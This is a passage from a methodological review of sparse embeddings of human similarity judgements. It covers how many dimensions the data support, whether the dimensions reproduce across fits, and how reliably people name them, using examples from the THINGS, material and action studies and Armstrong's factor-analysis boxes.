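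The same fact exposes a flaw in the derivation. The assumption about expected similarities covers the whole matrix, including the diagonal, so both tables must have the same expected sum of squared weights. But the bound relies on these sums differing by a factor of √(r/r*), which is possible only if r equals r*. The assumption would at least have to exclude the diagonal for the bound to apply to two different counts. As it stands, the bound doesn't justify treating 35 and 66 dimensions as interchangeable.

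### How many trials are enough

Muttenthaler and colleagues' bound on the number of trials also depends on the number of dimensions. They suggest using it to find the sample size "required to identify a representation" with a given number of objects and dimensions. However, its derivation shows that the bound does not establish identifiability in the sense used here.

Take m objects and d dimensions, and round every weight to one of k + 1 allowed values. For any one table chosen in advance, the probability that its error rate on n random trials misses its true error rate by ε or more, in a given direction, is at most exp(−2ε²n). This is Hoeffding's inequality. There are (k + 1)^(md) possible tables, so the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most that number times exp(−2ε²n). To keep the probability below δ, it is enough to have

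n ≥ [md log(k + 1) + log(1/δ)] / (2ε²)

The suggested settings are k = 4, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1. For 1,854 objects and 49 dimensions, md is 90,846 and log 5 is 1.609, so the numerator is about 146,218. Dividing by 0.02 gives the 7.3 million trials mentioned earlier. If the weights are multiples of 0.5, k = 4 allows values only up to 2, but the largest VICE weight for these objects was about 2.6. Allowing values up to 3 raises the number of trials to 8.8 million.

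The required number of trials is almost proportional to the number of dimensions. With k = 4, it is 5.2 million for 35 dimensions and 9.8 million for 66. Hebart and colleagues trained their 66-dimensional embedding on 4.10 million trials, fewer than half the number the formula gives, and the embedding predicts choices well.

The researcher has to supply d, so the formula can't be used to find the number of dimensions. It also gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another. The argument treats every possible table as a separate candidate and shows that, for all of them, performance on the training trials is a fair guide to performance on new ones.

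### Thirty pieces of wood

In a small data set, the number of dimensions can depend heavily on the model's settings. For *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, 56 people watched films of rotating wood veneers and chose which of two samples looked more like a third. Four people judged each of 1,218 triplets drawn from 30 samples. The researchers had expected three to five dimensions. They fitted a version of VICE with many combinations of learning rate and prior. Most fits had 8 to 11 dimensions, and the full range was 4 to 14.

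The five best models had 9, 8, 8, 9 and 5 dimensions. The researchers analysed the best one, which predicted 76.9% of held-out choices, compared with 50% for guessing and a ceiling of about 82%. They considered it representative because the meaning of the dimensions was "highly preserved" across the five, based on an average correlation of 0.922 between its similarity matrix and those of the other four. This correlation shows that the models give similar results for which woods look alike, but not that they have the same dimensions, since a rotation changes every dimension but not the similarity matrix. The dimensions of a nine-dimensional model also can't correspond one to one with those of a five-dimensional model.

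Other methods gave different numbers of dimensions. One estimate, based on how accurately embeddings of different sizes reproduce the choices, was six. In a separate experiment, people rated the samples on ten properties, such as roughness and glossiness, and five principal components accounted for 91.1% of the variance in the ratings. That analysis can detect only differences in the ten properties the researchers chose.

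Results of six and nine dimensions need not contradict each other, because the methods impose different constraints. According to the wood study, VICE favours sparse, non-negative dimensions but does not minimise their number. For example, it may use two dimensions to represent a range from dark to light. VICE's usual pruning rule, however, favours fewer dimensions here, because it requires each dimension to have at least six objects with reliable weights. Six objects are a fifth of the wood samples but only 0.3% of the THINGS objects.

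### Dimensions in the data and dimensions in the mind

Each of these numbers is how many columns a method can justify with a particular set of judgements. It may be higher than the number of properties that people use, because some columns describe noise or only one end of a property such as size. It may also be lower, because the data are too noisy or the objects too alike to reveal every property.

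The number of dimensions SRF selects depends strongly on the measurements. Mahner and colleagues also applied it to recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area of the brain, of macaques that had seen 1,854 THINGS images. It selected 78 dimensions, more than twice the 35 it selected for people's judgements. Each human similarity is an average of about eight noisy choices, and the 35 dimensions reproduce 61% of the variance in these similarities. The neural similarities come from a different formula applied to recordings from many electrodes, and the 78 dimensions reproduce 98% of their variance. The higher count is therefore little evidence that macaques distinguish objects in twice as many ways as people do. For another set of human judgements, which covered 92 images of faces, bodies and objects, SRF selected just two dimensions, although people can surely tell these images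 apart in more than two ways.

The number of dimensions also depends on what people compare. *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025) reports 36 dimensions from 1.8 million judgements of 600 photographs of 200 kinds of material. The best model of the wood veneers had nine dimensions. People can still see how metal differs from cloth, but they don't need that difference to choose between veneers.

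*Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* (Bockes, Hebart and Lingnau, 2025) tested more directly whether people use the dimensions that SPoSE returns. In the study, 21 people who were new to the task rated 20 videos on all 28 dimensions of an embedding of human actions. Each scale showed example videos instead of a verbal description. Similarities calculated from the ratings correlated at 0.78 with those calculated from the embedding. People can evidently recognise what the videos along a scale have in common and place new ones on it, which would be unlikely if the dimensions were meaningless by-products of the fit. The result is much weaker evidence that there are 28 dimensions. If the model had merged two dimensions or split one, people could probably have rated the videos on the new scales too, and the correlation might have been just as high.

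## Whether the same dimensions come back

If the data and the model's assumptions determine the columns of an embedding, a second fit should return the same columns, perhaps in a different order. Researchers check this by fitting the model several times and comparing the results. Fits to the same data can differ because each starts from different random weights and can stop at an embedding that no small change would improve, even though a better one exists.

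### Pairing the columns of two fits

The order of the columns is arbitrary, so column 7 of one fit may correspond to column 31 of another. Researchers find matching columns by correlating the weights in every column of the first fit with those in every column of the second. Two fits with 49 columns each give 2,401 correlations.

The simplest rule is *best match*, which pairs each column with the column of the other fit that correlates most strongly with it, so several columns can share a partner. *One-to-one matching* uses each partner only once and maximises the total correlation. There are about 6 × 10⁶² ways to pair 49 columns with 49 others, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one without trying them all.

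In this invented example, the first fit has columns for plants, green things and metal. The second fit combines plants and green things in column 1, and its column 2 is mostly noise.

| First fit | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 0.82 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Green | 0.81 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Metallic | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The best-match correlations are 0.82, 0.81 and 0.93, so all three dimensions seem to have returned. But one-to-one matching gives 0.82, 0.15 and 0.93, which shows that the second fit has no separate column for green things.

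Such cases need not be rare. If two columns have the same spread and correlate at ρ, their sum correlates with each of them at √((1 + ρ)/2), which reaches 0.80 when ρ is only 0.28. With best match and a threshold of 0.8, two columns correlated at 0.28 will therefore both count as reproduced even if the other fit has merged them.

### How a score can overstate agreement

Chance also inflates best-match scores, because each score is the highest of about 50 correlations. Correlations between unrelated columns vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of objects. The highest of 50 such correlations is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above zero. With 1,854 objects, this is a correlation of only 0.05, but with 36 objects and 16 candidate columns, the best match between unrelated columns averages about 0.30. One-to-one matching has the same problem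 because it also selects for high correlations.

Mahner and colleagues avoid this problem in SRF by matching the columns on some objects and scoring them on others:

1. Divide the objects at random into two halves.
2. Correlate the columns of two fits across the first half, and pair them with the Hungarian algorithm.
3. Keep these pairs and calculate their correlations across the second half.
4. Average the results over pairs of fits and 100 random divisions of the objects.

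If luck alone made two columns look alike in the first half, their correlation in the second half will be zero on average.

The last step of the procedure is harder to justify. It applies the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), to the average correlation r, which raises 0.92 to 0.96. The formula estimates how reliable a test would be if it had twice as many questions. But here the halves are sets of objects, and correlating two columns across fewer objects makes the result less precise, not systematically lower. Matching on half the objects may produce a few wrong pairs, which would lower the score, but the formula is not designed to correct for that.

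An average can also hide fits in which a dimension returns poorly. Hebart and colleagues average correlations after a Fisher z-transformation, which stretches the scale near 1, and then convert the result back. Suppose a dimension's correlation is 0.99 in half of the fits and 0.50 in the other half. The ordinary average is about 0.75, but their method gives 0.92.

Finally, dimensions can correlate at 0.8 even when the axes have rotated. If we rotate two uncorrelated columns with the same spread by an angle θ, each new column correlates with the old one at cos θ. Columns rotated by 35 degrees therefore still pass a threshold of 0.8, and columns rotated by 25 degrees pass 0.9. In the earlier example of the goat, the otter and the carthorse, the L1 penalty and the spike-and-slab prior gave axes that were 30 degrees apart.

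### The same data with new seeds

Zheng and colleagues fitted SPoSE 12 times to the original THINGS judgements, changing the random starting weights and the order of the trials. The fits had 47 to 50 dimensions. Between any two fits, an average of 38.75 dimensions, about four in five, matched at 0.8 or higher, leaving roughly ten in each without a close counterpart in the other. Differences in the number of dimensions explain few of these mismatches, because the largest fit had only three more than the smallest.

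Muttenthaler and colleagues compared SPoSE and VICE by running each with 20 random seeds on the objects, the adjectives and the foods. They found each dimension's best match in the other 19 fits and calculated the share of dimensions whose correlation with that match was above 0.8. The last column of this table is that share multiplied by the average number of dimensions.

| Data | Method | Dimensions (standard deviation) | Share reproduced | Number reproduced, roughly |
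|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects | VICE | 44 (1.59) | 87.01% | 38 |
| 1,854 objects | SPoSE | 52 (1.82) | 81.30% | 42 |
| 2,372 adjectives | VICE | 21 (0.77) | 76.76% | 16 |
| 2,372 adjectives | SPoSE | 22 (1.53) | 71.64% | 16 |
| 36 foods | VICE | 5 (0.95) | 87.38% | 4 |
| 36 foods | SPoSE | 16 (1.02) | 62.88% | 10 |

VICE reproduced a larger share of its dimensions than SPoSE on all three data sets, and the difference was statistically significant for objects and foods. A researcher who can run only one fit therefore has a good reason to prefer VICE. But SPoSE reproduced at least as many dimensions. VICE's higher share may come partly from its pruning rule, which removes columns with uncertain weights. Those columns are likely to be the ones that vary between seeds.

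The difference is clearest for the foods. About ten of SPoSE's columns reappeared across random seeds, twice as many as VICE kept in total. VICE's pruning rule requires six objects per column, which is a sixth of these foods. The two methods predicted people's choices about equally well, so we can't tell from accuracy or stability whether people compare these foods on five dimensions or ten.

Hebart and colleagues fitted the model to the 4.70 million judgements 72 times and published the most reproducible fit. To identify it, they found each dimension's best match in each of the other 71 fits and chose the fit with the highest average match. This is a sensible way to avoid publishing an unusual fit, but a single new fit will probably be somewhat less reproducible than the published one.

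Mahner and colleagues fitted SRF 30 times to each of eight data sets and scored the fits with their split-half procedure. The values in the last column below come from applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse.

| Data | Dimensions | Variance in similarities reproduced | Reported reliability | Without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of 92 faces, bodies and objects | 2 | 67% | >0.99 | >0.98 |
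| Ratings of 120 varied images | 6 | 86% | >0.99 | >0.98 |
| Ratings of 120 animal images | 10 | 90% | >0.99 | >0.98 |
| THINGS odd-one-out judgements | 35 | 61% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| CLIP, an AI model of images and text | 40 | 88% | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Word associations | 268 | – | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Recordings from macaque visual cortex | 78 | 98% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Scans of one person's brain | 78 | 99% | 0.82 | 0.69 |

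These scores are not directly comparable with those for SPoSE and VICE. Cross-validation set the number of SRF dimensions for each data set beforehand, so the number could not vary between seeds. The scores are also averages over all dimensions, so they could hide a few unstable dimensions among many stable ones.

Still, the average correlation of 0.92 for THINGS suggests that most of the 35 axes have little freedom to turn. SRF has no sparsity penalty, so if non-negativity left the axes much freedom, we would expect different seeds to produce different axes. This doesn't prove that the solution is unique, because all the fits draw their starting weights from the same distribution, and the algorithm might tend to move from there towards similar tables.

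A fit can reproduce the similarities accurately without having stable columns. The two sets of neural recordings have the best-reproduced similarities in the table but the least reliable columns. For the human brain scans, the chosen fit reproduces 99% of the variance in the similarities, but matched columns correlate at only about 0.69. Several quite different sets of columns probably reproduce these similarities almost equally well.

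SRF's final table is the most central of the 30 fits. Averaging all the fits instead can distort the similarities. If two fits with two dimensions differed by a 45-degree rotation, averaging their weights would shrink every similarity by 15%.

### Fewer materials

Changing the seed keeps the same objects, people and answers. *Core dimensions of human material perception* (the material study) also tested what happens when some of the stimuli are missing. On each trial, a person saw a photograph of a material, such as brass or fleece, and chose which of two others was more similar to it. Fitting SPoSE to these choices produced 36 dimensions.

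The material study first refitted the model to the full data with 50 new seeds and found the best match for each of the 36 dimensions in every new fit. The average correlation was above 0.9 for 28 dimensions and above 0.8 for 34. This looks better than the result for THINGS, where about a fifth of the dimensions had no match at 0.8. However, the material study applied the Fisher z-transformation before averaging, so a dimension could average above 0.9 and still have a poor match in many of the fits.

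Next, the researchers removed a random 18% of the materials and fitted the model 50 times to the rest. They also had to remove every trial that included one of those materials, about 45% of the total. The average reproducibility of the dimensions fell by only 0.07. Some of this drop may be due to having less data about the remaining materials, since each remaining photograph kept only about two thirds of its trials. Removing 45% of the trials at random while keeping all the materials would show how much of the drop is due to having less data.

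A third test examined whether the balance of the collection mattered. Metals and stones made up 56 of the 200 materials, so the researchers removed 36 of them and refitted the model another 50 times. The results were much like those after random removal, although dimensions such as "metallic" and "golden, shiny" deteriorated slightly more. Including fewer minerals made the "mineral" dimension less prominent but did not eliminate it.

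These tests are good evidence that the dimensions do not depend on a few particular photographs. But 20 metals and stones remained even in the third test, evidently enough for the model to find dimensions related to them. The tests do not show which dimensions would appear in a collection chosen by different criteria. The material study left out food, for example, and its researchers expect that including it would have added dimensions.

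### New trials and new people

Many of the 66 dimensions closely resemble the original 49, but this is not an independent replication because the 4.70 million judgements behind the 66 include the original 1.46 million, nearly a third of the data. An independent test would fit only the 3.24 million newer judgements and match the resulting dimensions to the original 49, but no one seems to have published such a test.

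Muttenthaler and colleagues divided the THINGS training set into parts to study small samples, which came close to testing whether the same dimensions come back. Two halves of the data share no trials, so dimensions that appeared in both could not be due to noise in particular answers. But they compared the predictions and the number of dimensions across these fits, not the dimensions themselves.

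No published test seems to have compared the dimensions of two separate groups of people, either. The THINGS data would allow one. Splitting the 12,340 participants into two equal groups would give each about 2.35 million judgements, well above the number behind the original 49 dimensions. Hebart and colleagues also collected participants' ages, so a test could compare younger and older people. There is too little data to build a separate table for each person. The average participant judged about 381 triplets, so most objects appear in at most one of that person's trials.

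Evidence from other populations is also missing. The workers who judged the THINGS objects and the materials were in the United States. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that a chef may classify foods differently from other people, and that a linguist probably has a more complex representation of adjectives. The material study similarly suggests that botanists and people who live in rainforests may distinguish plant materials much more finely. These guesses are reasonable, but no one has yet tested them by collecting odd-one-out judgements from such groups and matching the dimensions.

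### Which dimensions fail to return

In the material study, the dimensions that varied most between seeds also tended to be the least stable when materials were missing. The two measures of stability correlated at 0.90 across the 36 dimensions. Instability therefore seems to be a property of particular dimensions rather than chance variation between fits.

Given how the fitting procedure works, two kinds of dimension are likely to be unstable. One is a dimension whose average weight is close to the removal threshold of 0.02. If the weight is just above the threshold with one seed and just below it with another, SPoSE will keep the dimension in the first fit and discard it in the second. This can explain small changes in the number of dimensions, such as the range from 47 to 50.

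The other kind is a dimension that the fit could either merge with another or keep separate, with nearly the same value of the objective. In the earlier example of the fork, the key and the mirror, merging "metallic" with "shiny" made the predictions slightly worse but reduced the penalty. When these two effects almost cancel out, the starting point may determine whether a fit has one column or two. More data could settle such cases.

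An unstable dimension might still describe something people use, because some seeds may lead to worse tables than others and the dimension could appear only in the best fits. Researchers could check this by comparing the final value of the objective in fits with and without the dimension. If the values are practically equal, the data and the prior do not determine whether the dimension belongs in the table. If the fits with the dimension are clearly better, the instability comes from the optimisation.

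### Why a stable dimension can still be wrong

Repeated fits are a good way to expose ties. In the earlier example with the lobster, the tea bag and four other objects, the two tables would do equally well on SPoSE's objective. Some seeds would presumably lead to the columns for animal, food and tool, and others to "found in a kitchen", "working animals" and "meat". The best match between a column of one table and a column of the other is only 0.5, so the disagreement would be obvious.

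Repeated fits cannot reveal a bias that every fit shares. Suppose people compare the goat, the otter and the carthorse on the original animal and tool dimensions. The L1 penalty is lower for the rotated columns, so every SPoSE fit that finds the best table will return those columns, which are perfectly reproducible but wrong. VICE's prior favours the original columns, so VICE would return them just as reliably, and would be consistently wrong if people used the rotated columns instead.

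The prior can itself cause this stability. Zheng and colleagues note that the L1 penalty's tendency to merge similar dimensions "increases the reproducibility of the embedding". If people use "metallic" and "shiny" separately but the penalty always merges them, every seed gives the same merged column. A weaker penalty might separate them in some fits and not in others, which would lower the reproducibility score even though some of the fits would be closer to the truth.

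A penalty strong enough to reduce every weight to zero would make all fits identical, but it would also ruin the predictions. Even when two priors predict equally well, one may produce more reproducible dimensions simply because it constrains the fit more strongly. Reproducibility is therefore a poor basis for choosing between priors if the aim is to find the dimensions people use.

Dimensions that return with new trials are unlikely to describe noise in individual answers. If they also return with new people and new objects, they don't depend on a particular sample of either. But each new fit would use the same prior, so any bias it introduces could return even with more varied data.

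A researcher should treat a column as a discovery about how people compare objects only if good fits agree on it. Agreement alone isn't enough, because it may come from the data, the prior or both.

### Agreement between methods

Changing the prior would directly test its influence. If SPoSE, VICE and SRF all produced the same "metallic" column from the same judgements, that column probably would not depend on the form of the sparsity penalty.

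Even then, it could depend on an assumption that the methods share. All three forbid negative weights, for example, so none of them can represent a two-ended property such as size in a single column. To test the role of non-negativity, we would also need a method that fixes its axes in another way, such as individual-differences scaling, but that would need far more judgements from each person than THINGS has.

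Most published comparisons between methods do not examine whether different methods find the same dimensions. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared VICE with SPoSE on accuracy, number of dimensions, and how well each method's fits agreed, but did not report how many VICE dimensions have a counterpart in SPoSE. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* likewise reports agreement between the five best models on similarities rather than on individual dimensions.

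Mahner and colleagues write that SRF's dimensions match those from models built for a specific task. For the THINGS judgements, however, they show that SRF predicts choices and similarities about as well as SPoSE, and they did not match the two models' individual dimensions. SRF has 35 dimensions and SPoSE has 66, so one-to-one matching would leave at least 31 SPoSE dimensions unmatched. Their simulations with SPoSE's weights show that SRF can detect such dimensions when the similarities are generated from them, but not that it finds the same ones in people's judgements.

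Matching the two tables would require no new data. A researcher could pair the 35 SRF columns with 35 of the SPoSE columns using half of the objects, then report every correlation on the other half. If an SRF column combined two uncorrelated SPoSE columns of equal spread, it would correlate with each at about 0.71, so intermediate values would help identify merged dimensions. Adding VICE, fitted to the same 4.70 million judgements, would show which columns reappear when the sparsity prior changes but the model of people's choices does not.

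## How people name dimensions and how far they agree

A dimension that appears in every fit still has no name until someone looks at its objects and gives it one. One author named the 49 and the 66 object dimensions this way. Several research groups have also asked people outside the project to name dimensions, which shows how often people choose the same words.

### One naming experiment, step by step

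In *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, 21 laboratory participants named each of the 28 dimensions before rating videos on them.

For each dimension, participants saw up to 21 short videos on a seven-level scale, from very typical on the left to not typical at all on the far right. Each level had up to three videos, which participants could click to play. The model's weights determined where each video belonged on the scale, but the researchers chose the number of levels and the videos to represent them. The order of the dimensions and of the videos within each level varied between participants, but everyone apparently saw the same videos.

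Participants could type up to three labels. The researchers told them to consider the whole scale, not just its high end, and gave them a practice dimension, the monetary value of the objects involved in an action. This example suggests that a good answer can be an abstract property that comes in degrees. If participants had practised on videos with and without dogs, they might have named more categories.

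The researchers then corrected typing errors and, because all the participants were native German speakers, translated the labels into English with DeepL. Translation can merge words that people meant to keep apart. For example, *Handwerk* usually means a trade such as carpentry and *Handarbeit* can mean needlework, but both can become "handicraft" in English. Two of the published dimensions are called "craft" and "handicraft", and it is hard to tell from the names how they differ.

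Next, the researchers have to decide which labels count as the same. Suppose 20 people give 40 labels for a column with forks, keys and padlocks at the top. Eight people write "metallic", seven others write "metal", 11 write "shiny" and six write "silver", and the remaining eight labels are all different. "Shiny" is the most common label if the researchers count "metallic" and "metal" separately, but if they combine the two, the combined label leads "shiny" by 15 to 11.

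The last step is to choose a name. Bockes and colleagues showed the answers as word clouds, with more frequent labels in larger type. They also gave the translated answers to ChatGPT-4 and asked it to summarise them in one label, taking their frequency into account. But for the figure of six example dimensions, the researchers chose the names by looking at the top videos. The same dimension can therefore have a name from the researchers, a word cloud from the participants and a name from a language model.

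Researchers sometimes transfer names from one embedding to another. In their comparison of people with neural networks, Mahner and colleagues matched each column of their human embedding to the most strongly correlated column in an earlier embedding of the same judgements, and reused the labels people had given that earlier column. This avoids a new naming experiment, but the people who wrote the labels never saw the new columns. If two matched columns correlate only modestly, the labels may describe only part of the new one.

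### How the display affects the answers

If people see only the objects with the highest weights on a dimension, several names may fit, such as "small" and "hard" in the earlier example of the abacus, die, thimble and button. Also showing them a grape with zero weight on the dimension would count against "small", and an anvil with zero weight would count against "hard".

*Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* studied dimensions derived from brain responses instead of similarity judgements. For each dimension, 38 people saw only the 20 highest-scoring images and gave three to five labels for what the images had in common. A label had to refer to something visible, consist of one to three concrete words and complete the sentence "The images show…". These rules made the labels compatible with a data-driven procedure that the researchers ran afterwards,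 but they excluded answers such as "can be thrown". The researchers also deleted labels they considered too generic, such as "colorful images", even though that would be the correct label for a dimension that reflected how colourful an image was.

Showing people both ends of a dimension gives them more information for naming it. *A data-driven investigation of human action representations* (Dima, Hebart and Isik, 2023) used two sets of videos of everyday actions. People had arranged the videos by similarity, and a sparse non-negative factorisation of their arrangements gave nine dimensions for one set and ten for the other. New participants then saw the eight highest and eight lowest videos on each dimension and gave up to three labels. Some answered with a pair of opposites, such as "nature vs home", and the researchers kept only the first word. Keeping one word makes sense for a non-negative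 dimension, because the low end represents only the absence of something, but the first word has to describe the high end. If "nature" described the high end and someone had written "home vs nature", the rule would have kept the wrong word.

In *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing*, participants saw ten objects from each end of a dimension and gave up to five labels that best explained the difference. Some saw pictures of the objects and others only their names, so an accidental feature of a photograph could not influence everyone. However, the researchers told participants whether the dimension concerned vision, manipulation or function, which narrowed the likely answers.

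It is difficult to show the low end of a sparse dimension fairly because many objects tie for the lowest weight. In the 49-dimensional object embedding, an average dimension has a weight of zero for about 1,300 of the 1,854 objects. A researcher who wants to show participants the eight lowest objects has to choose them from those 1,300, and that choice determines whether participants see, for example, a grape or an anvil.

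An alternative is to show images from only part of the ranking. To name the dimensions of a neural network's embedding, Mahner and colleagues showed 12 people a grid of 30 images, with the most important images in the top row and images from around the 32nd percentile in the bottom row. In the 49-dimensional embedding, only about 29% of the weights in an average column are above zero, so the bottom row of a similar grid would probably show objects with no weight. People could see how the property fades but would see only a few of the many objects without it.

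### How much people agree

In 2020, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues asked participants to name the 49 object dimensions. In *How the mind sees the world*, Riesenhuber finds it striking that participants labelled most of them "easily and highly consistently". He gives no figure, and "most" implies that some were harder to name. His two examples, "food-related" and "red", are easy cases because an everyday word describes the highest-scoring objects well.

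In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, 20 observers saw images that ranged from high to low weights on each dimension and typed any labels they liked. They gave an average of 40.4 labels per dimension, or about two each. The three most frequent labels made up 81% of the responses on average. If this means 81% of all the labels, about 11 of the 20 observers gave each of the top three on average, which is strong agreement for a free-text task.

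The reported range of 15% to 85% is hard to reconcile with the average of 81%. If one of the 36 dimensions has only 15%, the other 35 must average almost 83%, even though none exceeds 85%. This is possible, but only if people agreed almost equally on dimensions as different as "paper" and "viscous". One of the figures may be a misprint. If the 15% is correct, at least one dimension has no generally accepted name, because its three most frequent labels account for only about six of 40 answers. One published name, "lines, long, vertical, tubular", also suggests disagreement, because it is a list that looks like a tie.

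Dima and colleagues measured agreement differently, treating two labels as related if they were close enough in a text-based word embedding. "Cooking" and "making food", for example, could count as agreement. For an average dimension, 50% of participants agreed on the top label in one experiment and 34% in the other, with 51 participants in each. The researchers set the cut-off so that the closest 10% of label pairs within dimensions counted as related, and a looser cut-off would have raised both figures. The method may also count some opposites as agreement, because words such as "indoors" and "outdoors" appear in similar contexts and can be close together in the embedding.

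These figures don't show that people agree more about materials than about actions, because the percentages depend on how agreement is measured. In the invented example with forks and keys, if we merge "metallic" and "metal", the three most frequent labels make up 80% of the 40 answers. The most frequent label makes up only 38% of the answers, although 75% of the people gave it.

### Why people might agree

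People may give a dimension the same name because they see the same property. The best evidence for this comes from tasks that don't require words. Dima and colleagues' participants, before naming the dimensions, saw seven videos with high weights on a dimension and one with a low weight, and had to pick the odd one out. They were correct 80% of the time in one experiment and 61% in the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing. People also agreed more on names in the experiment with the higher score, although the difference in naming agreement was not statistically significant.

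In the 2020 object study, as in the action study, participants rated items on dimensions that the researchers defined only by examples. Riesenhuber reports that these ratings could predict how similar people would find two objects. So people can use a dimension without being given a name for it, but the ratings don't show which name is right. If most of the metal objects are grey and shiny, "metal" and "grey and shiny" would lead to nearly the same ratings.

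Agreement also depends on vocabulary. "Red" is easy to agree on because everyone knows the word. People might see the texture of fleece just as clearly but divide their answers among "soft", "fluffy" and "woolly". Low agreement can therefore mean either that a dimension is unclear or that the language has no single obvious word for it.

Vocabulary may even affect the similarity judgements that the dimensions come from. In *Nameability affects subjective and objective measures of visual similarity*, people grouped shapes calibrated in earlier tests to look equally different from one another. They were more likely to put two shapes together if they shared a name. Zettersten (2020) tested the related idea that some of the features people use to categorise things come from the words of their language.

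The odd-one-out task doesn't force people to describe dimensions in words, which Riesenhuber considers an advantage, but they can still silently name what they see. If they do, some dimensions may partly reflect the words they have available. A label could then accurately describe how English speakers compare objects but not apply to speakers of another language. The action study is somewhat reassuring because German speakers could name dimensions derived from the similarity judgements of workers in the United States, though English and German are closely related.

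A third possible reason people agree is that they all saw the same few images. An average column of the 49-dimensional embedding has about 530 objects with weights above zero, so the top 20 are less than 4% of them. If these are all forks, keys and padlocks, a hundred people may write "metal" even if grey plastic pipes come next. Adding participants makes us more certain of what people call the images they saw, but not of what the rest of the column has in common. Showing each participant a different sample from the column would help test whether they still agree.

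Dima and colleagues came close to doing this, because their two experiments used different videos and different participants. Five dimensions had similar names in both: eating, nature or outdoors, learning or reading, chores or cleaning, and work. A few unusual videos can't explain this overlap, but some of the names may have recurred because the researchers chose both sets of videos from the same 18 categories of activity, which included eating, reading, housework and working.

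### Names from language models

Researchers have used language models both to summarise people's labels and to label dimensions in place of people. Bockes and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 to summarise. It received only the participants' words, so a match with their labels is not independent evidence that its label is right. A summary may also be broader than any of the answers. If half the participants wrote "cooking" and half wrote "cutting", the model might reasonably produce "kitchen work", which nobody wrote. Because the researchers requested a single label, the result doesn't show whether people agreed.

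As an alternative to human observers, whose answers might be biased, the material study used a language model to look for properties shared by the materials with high weights on a dimension. The results closely matched the observers' labels for dimensions that did not depend purely on the appearance of the images, such as "mineral".

That exception probably arises because the method used data about materials, not individual photographs. The study had three photographs of each material, and they could look quite different. On a scale where 1 means that people always chose two images as the more similar pair, photographs of brick had an average similarity of 0.97 to each other, but photographs of onyx only 0.60. The average for photographs of different materials was 0.50. It is therefore hard to predict how people judged a particular picture of onyx from the material alone. More generally,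 the similarity of the materials' names in a text-based embedding explained only 11% of the variance in people's similarity judgements.

A model that takes the photographs as input might do better on colour and texture. A fair test would give it the same display as the human participants and count its answers in the same way. Even then, its agreement with people could come from a shared vocabulary, since language models learn from human writing.

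### What a single word leaves out

Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues, who ran the material study, warn against treating the most frequent label as a perfect summary of a dimension. In their view, words alone probably can't capture every nuance, and the danger is that later studies will rely on the names and ignore the weights.

A dimension's name doesn't indicate degree. Almost all of the 600 images have some weight on the "mineral" dimension, although the name sounds like a category that a material either belongs to or doesn't. The dimension therefore ranks nearly every image, including many that nobody would call a mineral, and the name doesn't explain why one of those should rank above another.

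The label "mineral" also gives little information about images at the low end of the dimension. Weights on "mineral" and "fabric" have a correlation of −0.51, so images with little weight on "mineral" are often fabrics. Someone who compared only stones with fabrics might call the dimension "hard". Images of wood would help decide between the two names, because wood is hard but not a mineral.

Properties that occur together also make dimensions hard to name. In this embedding, "hot" and "red" are separate dimensions, but images with high weights on one tend to have high weights on the other. People looking at the top images of the "hot" dimension might therefore call it "red", which would fit most of those images.

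A one-word label is especially misleading for a mixed dimension. Suppose 12 of 20 people write "plants" for the old dimension that combined plants with the colour green, and the other eight write "green". Both answers are correct, since each describes one part of the mixture. If the researchers publish only "plants", readers won't know why a green bottle has a high weight on the dimension.

Publishing the other labels helps to avoid this. The material study provides word clouds for all 36 dimensions and lists every label with more than 20% agreement. But frequencies alone don't show whether two labels name the same property. "Plants" and "vegetation" could split the answers in the same proportions as "plants" and "green". To tell these cases apart, we need to look at the weights of objects that only one of the words describes, such as a green bottle or a dead tree.

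## How to test whether a label is right

People can find sensible names for dimensions even when the dimensions don't match the properties behind the data. Armstrong (1967) demonstrated this in *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis* with invented data, so he knew what the analysis should have found. In his story, an analyst called Tom Swift needs a short way to classify 63 metal boxes.

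### Good names for the wrong factors

Armstrong chose each box's thickness, width and length at random from whole numbers up to 4, 4 and 6 respectively, with thickness never greater than width and width never greater than length. He made seven boxes from each of nine metals and took the metals' physical properties from a handbook. Swift's staff recorded 11 measurements of every box. Five of them (thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound) determine the other six, such as volume and weight.

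Swift doesn't know this. He runs a principal component analysis, keeps three factors by a standard rule, rotates them while keeping them at right angles to each other, and names each one after the measurements that correlate with it at 0.70 or more.

| Swift's name | Measurements behind it |
|---|---|
| Compactness | Thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight, total edge length |
| Intensity | Density, cost per pound |
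| Shortness | Length, internal diagonal, cross-sectional area |

The three factors account for 90.7% of the variance. A reader given only that figure and the names would have no reason to suspect that the boxes vary in five basic ways, or that "compactness" combines thickness with width. When Swift adds nine more measurements, such as hardness and melting point, he gets five factors that account for almost 90% of the variance. He calls them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

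Armstrong has Swift struggle over several of these names, which are hard to refute because they are vague. "Compact" can mean small or dense, and only the first meaning fits the factor. "Intensity" could refer to density or to price. Lead is dense and cheap, so it would help decide between the two, but the name "intensity" doesn't commit Swift to any prediction about lead.

Even a precise label can be wrong if two properties nearly always vary together. Surface area and volume correlate at 0.969 across the boxes, so Swift could easily conclude they are the same thing. Armstrong points out that a very thin box would prove him wrong. For example, a plate measuring 3 by 3 by 0.5, which is thinner than any box in the collection, has the same surface area as a cube with sides of 2 (24), but its volume is 4.5 and the cube's is 8.

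Armstrong's remedy is to write down which factors to expect, and how many, before running the analysis. In the working-paper version of the article, Armstrong admits that he and other analysts had often tried one combination after another until the factors looked the way they wanted. Before looking beyond the top of the ranking, a researcher naming a column can likewise write down which objects should have high, middling and low weights if the name is right.

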